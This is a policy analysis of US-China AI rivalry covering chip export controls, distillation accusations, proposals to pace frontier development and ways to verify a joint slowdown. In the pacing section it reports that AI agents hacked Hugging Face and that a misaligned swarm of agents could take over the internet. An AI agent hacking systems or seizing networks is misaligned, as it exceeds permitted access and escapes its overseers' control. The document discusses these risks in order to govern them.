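The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, though it has loosened the limits at times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration soon said that it would not enforce the rule. It formally cancelled most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing. These are the main rules now:

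| What a Chinese company might want | American rule |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips | No sales to China |
| Nvidia's H200, from the previous generation | Case-by-case licences since January 2026, with a 25% tariff |
| Computing time in a foreign data centre | Chip suppliers need a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount |
| Chips diverted through Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Sales to these countries need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers |

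The last two rules took effect on 19 November. Before then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent it in Malaysia. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" of this sort.

The limit on renting is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. That is enough to run a business's AI services but far too little to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

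The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI dialogue with China, so his department handles both the pressure and the talks.

Congress may soon tighten export controls further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senators have also proposed tracking chips after export and making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on chipmaking tools (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American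 AI*, 2026). Congress had not passed the package by 4 December.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have probably had their largest effect on the amount of compute in China. China has added far less compute than the United States since 2022, but American companies also spend far more on data centres, so there would have been a gap without any controls. The best evidence that the controls matter is the scale of the smuggling described earlier, since few companies would pay a smuggler if they could buy from Nvidia.

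The effect of chip export controls on Chinese models is less clear. Estimates of how far these models lag start in 2023, after the controls began, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Chinese companies may have made up for missing chips with more efficient training, rented computers and distillation. The lag might be shorter without the controls, but nobody has a good estimate of how much shorter.

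The clearest evidence on domestic chipmaking comes from what happened after Washington loosened an export control. It began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In July a senior American official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August China was admitting a limited number under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that buyers had to keep most of their American-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

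Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so it was now Beijing that kept these chips out of mainland data centres.

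China's leaders apparently want to protect their own chipmakers even when Chinese AI companies are short of compute. This supports the argument that export controls push a rival towards independence, and it suggests that lifting them later does not undo the effect. But China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, and Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's. China's decision to keep foreign chips out is also evidence against the idea that it puts racing to superintelligence above all its other goals, since a government that expected a decisive contest within two or three years would probably have let them in.

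### The distillation dispute

A company that cannot buy enough chips can still benefit from other companies' computing power through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's developer has already run the expensive experiments that made those answers good.

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. They describe millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and hid where requests came from by using a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". The agencies say Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable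 5 to train Kimi K3. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The agencies give dates that cannot all be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and long after R1's release. DeepSeek later updated V3, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns.

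ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance. On the day of the US accusation, Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us."

If Bessent is right, the United States can slow down without being overtaken, because a follower that depends on copying the leader must slow down too, at least once it has caught up. If the Chinese ministry is right, an American slowdown would soon end the American lead. Each government's account is therefore hard to reconcile with its wider position, since Washington resists slowing down and Beijing complains that American controls hold it back. The truth is probably in between, because distillation can bring a company close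 to the frontier cheaply, but a company with good researchers could then make further progress without copying.

The dispute could also hinder joint safety work. The agencies advise American companies to look for unusual patterns of use and to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model for dangerous abilities would send thousands of systematic questions, as a distiller does. If the company mistook it for a distiller, the laboratory would get misleading results without knowing it. Governments that want to test each other's models would need to register the testers in advance.

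### Have the controls stopped the talks?

If pressure made China unwilling to talk, the dialogue should have suffered in 2026. The two governments instead kept talking through a series of disputes:

- In June, soon after the presidents had agreed to an AI dialogue, China's Commerce Ministry protested at American efforts to close chip "loopholes", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The dialogue went ahead in September.
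- The distillation accusations came about two weeks before that dialogue. The governments still agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.
- In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the Commerce Ministry's "strong dissatisfaction", but not a threat to end the talks.
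- On 16 November Washington announced the new limits on rented computing. China's Foreign Ministry called them "typical economic coercion", according to 蔺 (2026), in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*. Three days later Trump and Xi met warmly in Shenzhen and agreed that some guardrails were a good idea.

The controls have therefore not prevented modest agreements. But China would have to give up much more to accept a limit on training than to accept an incident channel, which requires almost nothing of it. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry threatens countermeasures and says the November rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. Chinese officials who believe this would have reason to doubt American promises on more important matters.

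The controls also affect how easily each side could check compliance with an agreement. Smuggling and transfer stations hide compute that inspectors would need to count. But the November rule makes foreign data centres identify their Chinese users, and a law on chip tracking would produce records of where chips are, which an agreement could also use. Controls that are easy to evade may be the worst for verification, because they encourage concealment without producing reliable information.

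### Chips for safety

In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would loosen its chip controls and China would promise stronger AI safety measures. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment rejected the idea just before the May summit. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he argues that both countries already have an interest in managing the most extreme risks. He notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for such risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. Singer would keep chips out of the talks and discuss only extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. The Chinese delegation in Geneva, by contrast, had wanted the controls lifted.

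His article does not spell out the case against the trade, but there are good reasons to be wary of it. A government could abandon its safety promise the day after receiving chips that will work for years. More chips would also let China train stronger models, which might increase the danger the trade was meant to reduce. If China's leaders would adopt a safety test anyway, the United States would gain nothing by trading chips for it. Regular trades might even encourage Beijing to delay safety measures until it got an offer.

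These arguments are weaker if China has to give up something it values. A laboratory test serves Chinese interests whatever the United States does, but a limit on training might leave China behind for good. The race models suggest a laggard often needs compensation before it will join a pause. Washington could reduce its risk by offering something it can take back, such as computing time in a data centre outside China. The November rule would require a licence for this, which the US government could grant for as long as China kept its side of the deal.

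Chips may also be less useful in bargaining than American negotiators assume, since Beijing has been turning away H200s. Beijing might value chipmaking tools much more, but they would help China escape American controls permanently. Domestic politics is another obstacle. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

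### Using trade as a threat

In October, after several AI company leaders had called for a slower pace, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that instead of offering China more trade, Washington must be ready to threaten to "throttle" trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

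The threat of trade restrictions is meant to make refusing a deal worse for China. Its success depends on China expecting restrictions if it refuses and no restrictions if it accepts. Suppose a pacing deal would leave China 10 units worse off and restrictions would leave it 30 units worse off. If China sees a 60% chance of restrictions after refusing and a 10% chance after accepting, accepting reduces its expected loss from restrictions by 15 units, which is more than it loses from the deal, so it should accept. If it sees a 40% chance of restrictions even after accepting, the reduction is only 6 units and it should refuse. The United States might then threaten harsher measures, but a clearer promise not to impose restrictions if China accepts would work just as well.

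American policy in 2026 made threats of new controls more believable and promises to lift them less so. Washington imposed controls days before a summit, so China can hardly dismiss a threat of more. But Washington did not link those controls to any safety demand. If Congress passes the 18-month ban on Blackwell chips, the president may be unable to lift it as a reward.

The president may also hesitate to carry out a large threat. When Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had acted too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, Trump suggested that officials might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The two countries have a trade truce until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals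 that American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and the United States soon agreed to a truce.

A threat to withhold only H200 chips would have little force while Beijing is refusing most of them. Washington would have more leverage if it threatened to restrict chipmaking tools, rented computing power or access to American consumers, though restricting ordinary trade would also hurt American companies and shoppers.

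The largest difficulty is that the United States would have to accept the same deal. Trump has shown no wish to slow American companies, and if they did not slow down too, a threat to punish China for refusing to do so would look like an attempt to win the race. Goldstein and Salib's proposal is therefore more credible as a second step, after the United States has shown that it will limit its own developers.

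### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a harsher form of pressure, the threat of sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argue that something like it already exists because large AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

If they are right, a lead is worth less than it appears, because the leader cannot turn it into dominance without provoking an attack. Both sides would then have a reason to agree on what they may build. The weaker side would also gain bargaining power, since it could threaten the leader's frontier model without having one of its own.

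The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weakness. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an attack it can see. To stop a rival's bid for dominance in AI, it would have to act beforehand, on a guess about what is happening inside a computer and what its owner intends. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making such a bid in any year, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. In 1,000 such years, there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that acted on every alarm would be attacking a harmless project about two times out of three, and the rival might respond with force.

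Threats of this kind also encourage each side to hide or protect its projects, which makes an agreement harder to verify. Clear rules about what counts as a bid for dominance, and inspections to check for one, would reduce the danger, but governments able to agree on those might not need the threat.

### Preparing to survive second place

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest a less aggressive approach, in which the United States prepares to "ride out" the arrival of AGI whoever builds it first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable partly because each could survive a first strike and still respond.

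The strategy could help an agreement even though it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, because a government that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or to attack a rival that is ahead. This corresponds to a smaller advantage for the winner, which made restraint easier in the race models. The United States could begin without China's consent, and much of the work, such as repairing software and protecting power grids, would also help defend against criminals and rogue AI.

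Resilience cannot help a country recover from an AI catastrophe that kills most people, and defences built over several years might fail against a rival whose AI improved tenfold in a few months. Some measures could also look threatening, since a system for defeating Chinese AI weapons would leave China more exposed to American ones. Repairing hospitals' software doesn't have this drawback, so it seems a sensible place to start.

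### Does talk of a race weaken safety rules at home?

A government that wants to stay ahead may also remove rules that slow its own companies. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a way to protect national security. It rests on three assumptions:

- **The extra speed produces a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
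- **Regulation slows innovation a great deal.** He points to research on environmental rules, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness, and to companies that say clear rules help them.
- **A faster country is a safer one.** He argues that weaker oversight makes disinformation, biological weapons and eventually uncontrollable AI more likely, and that these would harm the country that deregulated too.

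The third argument is the strongest because it does not depend on how fast rivals catch up. The first is weaker because Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Chinese models have stayed several months behind for years, and a lead that a country keeps renewing may be valuable even if each advance spreads quickly. The evidence on environmental rules is only an analogy. A limit on emissions can lead a carmaker to design a better engine, but a six-month wait for safety tests only delays an AI company.

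Abiri's account of the politics is convincing for the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and California, home to most of the leading American developers, later adopted rules on reporting AI incidents.

Other competitors have regulated too. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 while trying to catch up with both leaders. China began requiring security assessments for many public chatbots in August 2023, when its companies were well behind. Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan observes that Beijing regulated AI "and then Chinese AI companies took off". The rules clearly did not prevent that success, though they did not necessarily cause it.

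China's regulators made allowances for competition by softening their first draft and exempting models that companies do not offer to the public, which left developers free to experiment. Many of the remaining rules control political content, which the Communist Party wants with or without a race. Competing states can evidently regulate when a rule serves their own purposes or places little burden on developers. Neither the United States nor China has yet passed a national law limiting how fast its companies may develop frontier AI, the kind of limit that would raise the greatest fear of falling behind.

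## How could a joint slowdown be agreed and checked?

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories argued that the world may need the option to buy time, but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical tools and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

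### From an open letter to a delayed training run

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. On 12 September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research that summer and that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

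Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this at once.
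- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing the AI race. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and the White House pushed back, according to Goertzel's (2026) critical essay on the proposal. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. Outside evaluators partly address this objection, but without a law the companies would still choose the pace.

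Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break competition law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes American legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, AI's role in improving AI, and the overall pace of development. Anthropic also took two steps on its own. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants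 the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. The first three estimates below come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and the last from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
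|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before AI has dangerous capabilities |
| New models wait 14 days before helping with AI research | About 2 weeks before AI can fully automate AI research |
| The same wait, but 60 to 90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months before AI can fully automate AI research |
| Companies spend at most 15% of their compute on making AI more capable, from January 2027 | About a year before an intelligence explosion |

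Postponing the training run gains so little time because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Its competitors have no duty to wait either. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this delay, and the estimates for the waiting periods are medians with wide ranges. Even so, it seems that a company acting alone could demonstrate a method of pacing but not gain much time from it. If it waited long enough to matter, it would probably lose its lead to companies that did not wait.

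The same problem arises between countries. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a purely American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. The size of this effect depends on the disputed role of distillation, discussed earlier.

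### The terms of a slowdown

Negotiators would first have to choose what to limit. The main candidates differ in how easily a developer could get round them.

| What the agreement limits | Example | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | No run above a fixed number of computing operations | Use better algorithms to get more from the same compute |
| Compute for research | At most 15% for work that makes AI more capable | Describe such work as safety research |
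| Automated AI research | A new model may not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days | Use the model secretly inside the company |
| Deployment | Governments may block the release of a dangerous model | Keep using the model without releasing it |

A limit on deployment is the easiest to observe, since customers notice when a company releases a model. But it does not slow an AI system that is improving its successor inside a laboratory. A limit on research compute addresses that danger more directly and might cost companies less than it seems. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its compute used to make AI more capable from 64% to 19%, and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company would earn more now in exchange for slower progress later.

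Proposed training caps vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set an absolute cap. The caps range from 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as MAGIC's, to 10²⁷, which would allow a training run about 26 times as large as the one that produced Llama 3.1 405B. Any fixed cap also allows more capable models as algorithms improve, so negotiators would need a procedure for lowering it.

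An agreement that ends on a fixed date gives each side a reason to prepare to race as soon as it expires. If it lasts until safety research has caught up, as pacing does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, somebody has to judge when that has happened. A government that expects to gain from racing would probably reach that judgment sooner than its rival. One compromise is a short agreement that both sides can renew, with the cap rising gradually when the agreement ends.

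The United States and China would have to bind their own companies by law, because a promise between presidents doesn't stop a private laboratory. Countries that host large data centres would need to join soon afterwards, or a company could move its training there. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set a condition before the September talks, saying that Washington must first prove that any rules work equally well against American companies.

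An agreement also has to specify what happens after a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends once inspectors have detected a violation, but detection deters nobody unless a response follows. If the only response is to abandon the agreement, a government that values it may ignore small violations. Graded responses are more believable. For example, a suspected country might have ten days to explain itself and thirty to admit inspectors. If it refused, the other side could exceed the cap by as much as the suspected breach. Trade restrictions or sabotage, both discussed earlier, would be harsher responses.

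### A scenario for 2040 and an agenda for September

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes where such an agreement might lead. Its "Plan A" is a fictional scenario, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The countries also deliberately enter what the paper calls "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

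Publishing all research would reduce the reward for winning and make it harder to hide a sudden advance. But it would give anyone with a secret data centre the best available methods, so Plan A relies heavily on knowing where the chips are. Letting other companies catch up would be a large concession for the United States, which would give up its lead in return for safety and a promise it could check.

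The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote for the meeting immediately ahead. It proposed that American and Chinese officials do five things in September:

- set up an emergency channel for urgent AI safety concerns;
- define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- create a working group on pacing;
- declare that both countries should publish research on alignment and control;
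- have their presidents issue a joint statement on loss of control and pacing.

By early December the governments had agreed to the channel and to a further dialogue. They had not announced a shared definition of a threat, a commitment to publish alignment research or a joint statement on pacing. The Center for American Progress did not propose a cap, a duration or a penalty, so agreeing to everything it proposed would not by itself have slowed AI development.

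The two proposals fit together as first and last steps, with most of the difficult bargaining in between. The first step, an emergency channel and a working group, would not reduce either country's advantage, while the last, Plan A, would end the American lead. To get from one to the other, Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and says pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That reassures Americans, but a Chinese negotiator could fairly conclude that China was being asked to accept second place.

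### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

No inspector can check whether a country is "keeping AI under human control". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues examine how governments could turn such goals into concrete claims and then verify them. The twelve authors include both Chinese and Western researchers. Take an invented agreement with a training cap:

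1. The shared goal is that no developer should build a system it cannot control.
2. The governments turn this into a rule that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations until both agree to raise the limit.
3. Each government then makes specific claims. It says that it has declared all its large data centres, that a log lists every job they ran in March, and that no job exceeded the cap.
4. Inspectors decide what evidence would support or disprove each claim.

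Other agreements would require checking other claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples such as the claim that a data centre is running only a model that has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Claims about known computers are much easier to check than the claim that no others exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists proving a negative among the main challenges, along with the conflict between transparency and security.

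Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches. **Oversight-based verification** relies on people. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, describes inspectors who work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them, and examine the hardware. This approach is the most mature of the three. Bank supervisors already work this way, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests the existing international inspections of civilian nuclear sites in China as a precedent for AI.

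Inspectors cannot inspect a site they do not know about, and staff may mislead them about the sites they do visit. Inspectors may also learn commercial or military secrets. A government might therefore prefer that companies report on themselves, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers, who can reveal what inspectors would miss.

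**Proof-based verification** is meant to protect those secrets. According to Lawfare, one party can use cryptography to run a program on private data and prove to another that the result is correct without showing the data. Suppose a company wants to prove that a training run stayed below the cap. It first gives the other side a digital fingerprint of its records, which would no longer match if anyone altered them. It then runs an agreed program that adds up the operations. The other side receives the total and a proof that the program used the original records.

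Such proofs are not yet practical for frontier training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats them as a possible alternative once they mature. Even a perfect proof shows only that the company counted the recorded work correctly, so it cannot reveal a second, unrecorded training run on other chips.

**Infrastructure-based verification** builds the checks into the data centre. In the same system overview, devices called network taps record the data that passes between computers. The operator commits to these records before learning which parts inspectors will choose, and a computer cut off from outside networks then tests a random sample. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If an operator falsified 1% of its records, checking 300 pieces at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false piece.

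This approach is less mature than ordinary inspection, and the taps cannot monitor chips that nobody has connected to them. A country might also suspect its rival of putting a backdoor in the equipment. Harack and colleagues consider one such scheme potentially workable. It would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for private calculations. They are less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where governments are unlikely to accept inspection.

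### A hidden data centre

All of these checks work best on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a cap into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding those already hidden. They think the first two are manageable, because inspectors can insist on cutting the power to a known site if monitoring fails, and new chips can be tracked from the few factories in the world that can make advanced ones. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the sites get smaller.

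By one calculation from Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are traceable to an owner. Researchers could probably trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster is unlikely to contain more chips than that.

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, a figure chosen for illustration, and a government secretly wants to train a model with ten times as many. The training times assume that a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum speed.

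| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach the cap | Time to reach ten times the cap | How visible the site is if nobody disguises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | Easy to see from a satellite |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 7.9 years | 79 years | Looks like a hospital or hotel |

At this cap, inspectors can ignore a site with 1,000 chips. The danger is a site with 100,000, which is also the easiest to find. If the cap had to fall to 10²⁴ operations, a 1,000-chip site would reach it in 29 days, so inspectors would also have to check small sites, which are harder to find.

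A government has to detect a violation early enough to respond. Suppose satellites, spies and purchase records together give it a 15% chance each month of finding the site with 100,000 chips, and it needs three months to confirm the discovery and act. It must then find the site within the first 6.5 months of the 9.5-month run. Its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.85^6.5, or about 65%.

If the site takes a year to build and inspectors can also detect it during construction, their chance of finding it rises to about 95%. But if the site is already complete and better algorithms let the cheater train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the run takes only 3.2 months. Inspectors then have less than a week to find the site, and their chance falls to about 3%. All these probabilities are illustrative, but they suggest that the most dangerous site is one that a government finished before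 signing. The two sides would therefore need to exchange and check their chip records before the agreement takes effect.

Satellites are a good start because they need no permission from the country under suspicion. In the research that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. This was a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. A government could also disguise a large site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might power 100,000 chips without using the public grid. Other countries would then have to rely more on spies and whistleblowers than on satellites.

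*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that need little or no access from those that require either the suspected country's approval or rules about advanced hardware. A sensible agreement would start with the first kind and use them to decide where to demand an inspection. Satellite images cannot show whether a large data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

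### Missiles and germs

The Soviet Union complied with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which had close inspections, but secretly broke another arms control agreement that had none. The INF Treaty banned Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited declared bases, watched the missiles being destroyed, and kept watch outside one missile factory in each country. There they checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, without needing to learn everything that went on inside the factory.

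The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited the development and possession of germ weapons but included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme through a network of apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

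Some Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too. Nobody could prove them wrong, because the United States had closed its weapons programme without giving Soviet inspectors a way to confirm the closure. A lack of checks can therefore turn a trust dilemma into a race even if one side keeps its word.

Like missiles, large AI clusters are expensive and need specialised factories, and inspectors can count them. But the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, just as one biology laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. An AI agreement would therefore need both checks on equipment, like those in the INF Treaty, and a way to examine how the equipment is used. The INF Treaty mostly avoided having to examine use by banning a whole class of missiles.

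*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips could become a problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors solved. The preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private data, and building an initial system, even an incomplete one, that governments could extend quickly.

An agreement intended to last also needs checks that last as long. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Continued inspections might not have prevented the dispute.

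### Would the governments agree?

On 8 September Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Vice-President Vance had earlier raised the same objection with less certainty. Asked whether the United States might pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, and wondered whether China would pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this problem an assurance dilemma, which is similar to the trust dilemma described earlier.

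Better verification could change Bessent and Vance's position on a joint slowdown if they mean what they say, but it would not persuade an administration that wants to win whatever China does. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact does not need trust if it has shared warning signs and brakes that each side can enforce. The arms control record partly supports this. The American and Soviet governments did not trust each other when they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles in 1987, but both had already decided that they wanted those missiles gone.

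Beijing has not shown that it wants a slowdown. China's Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion between two Carnegie Endowment researchers. Singer attributes this partly to fear that the United States is trying to contain China's economy, but thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The Center for American Progress adds that the Communist Party could support pacing out of self-interest, because a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten its rule.

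If China refuses, Lifland proposes that the United States resume development only as fast as it needs to stay ahead, while trying to slow China. Amodei also wants to keep export controls while seeking China's cooperation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei argues America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he supports three bills to tighten the controls. As discussed earlier, though, tighter controls may make China less willing to agree.

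Leicht's objections concern the United States. The companies have not agreed on what counts as pacing, Trump has shown no interest in it, and Congress seems unlikely to act in time. Leicht also warns that if even one major developer refuses to join, almost as much risk remains. A law binding every American developer would solve that problem within the United States. It would also answer CCTV's demand for proof that the rules apply to American companies, so making pacing work domestically might make it easier to negotiate with China.

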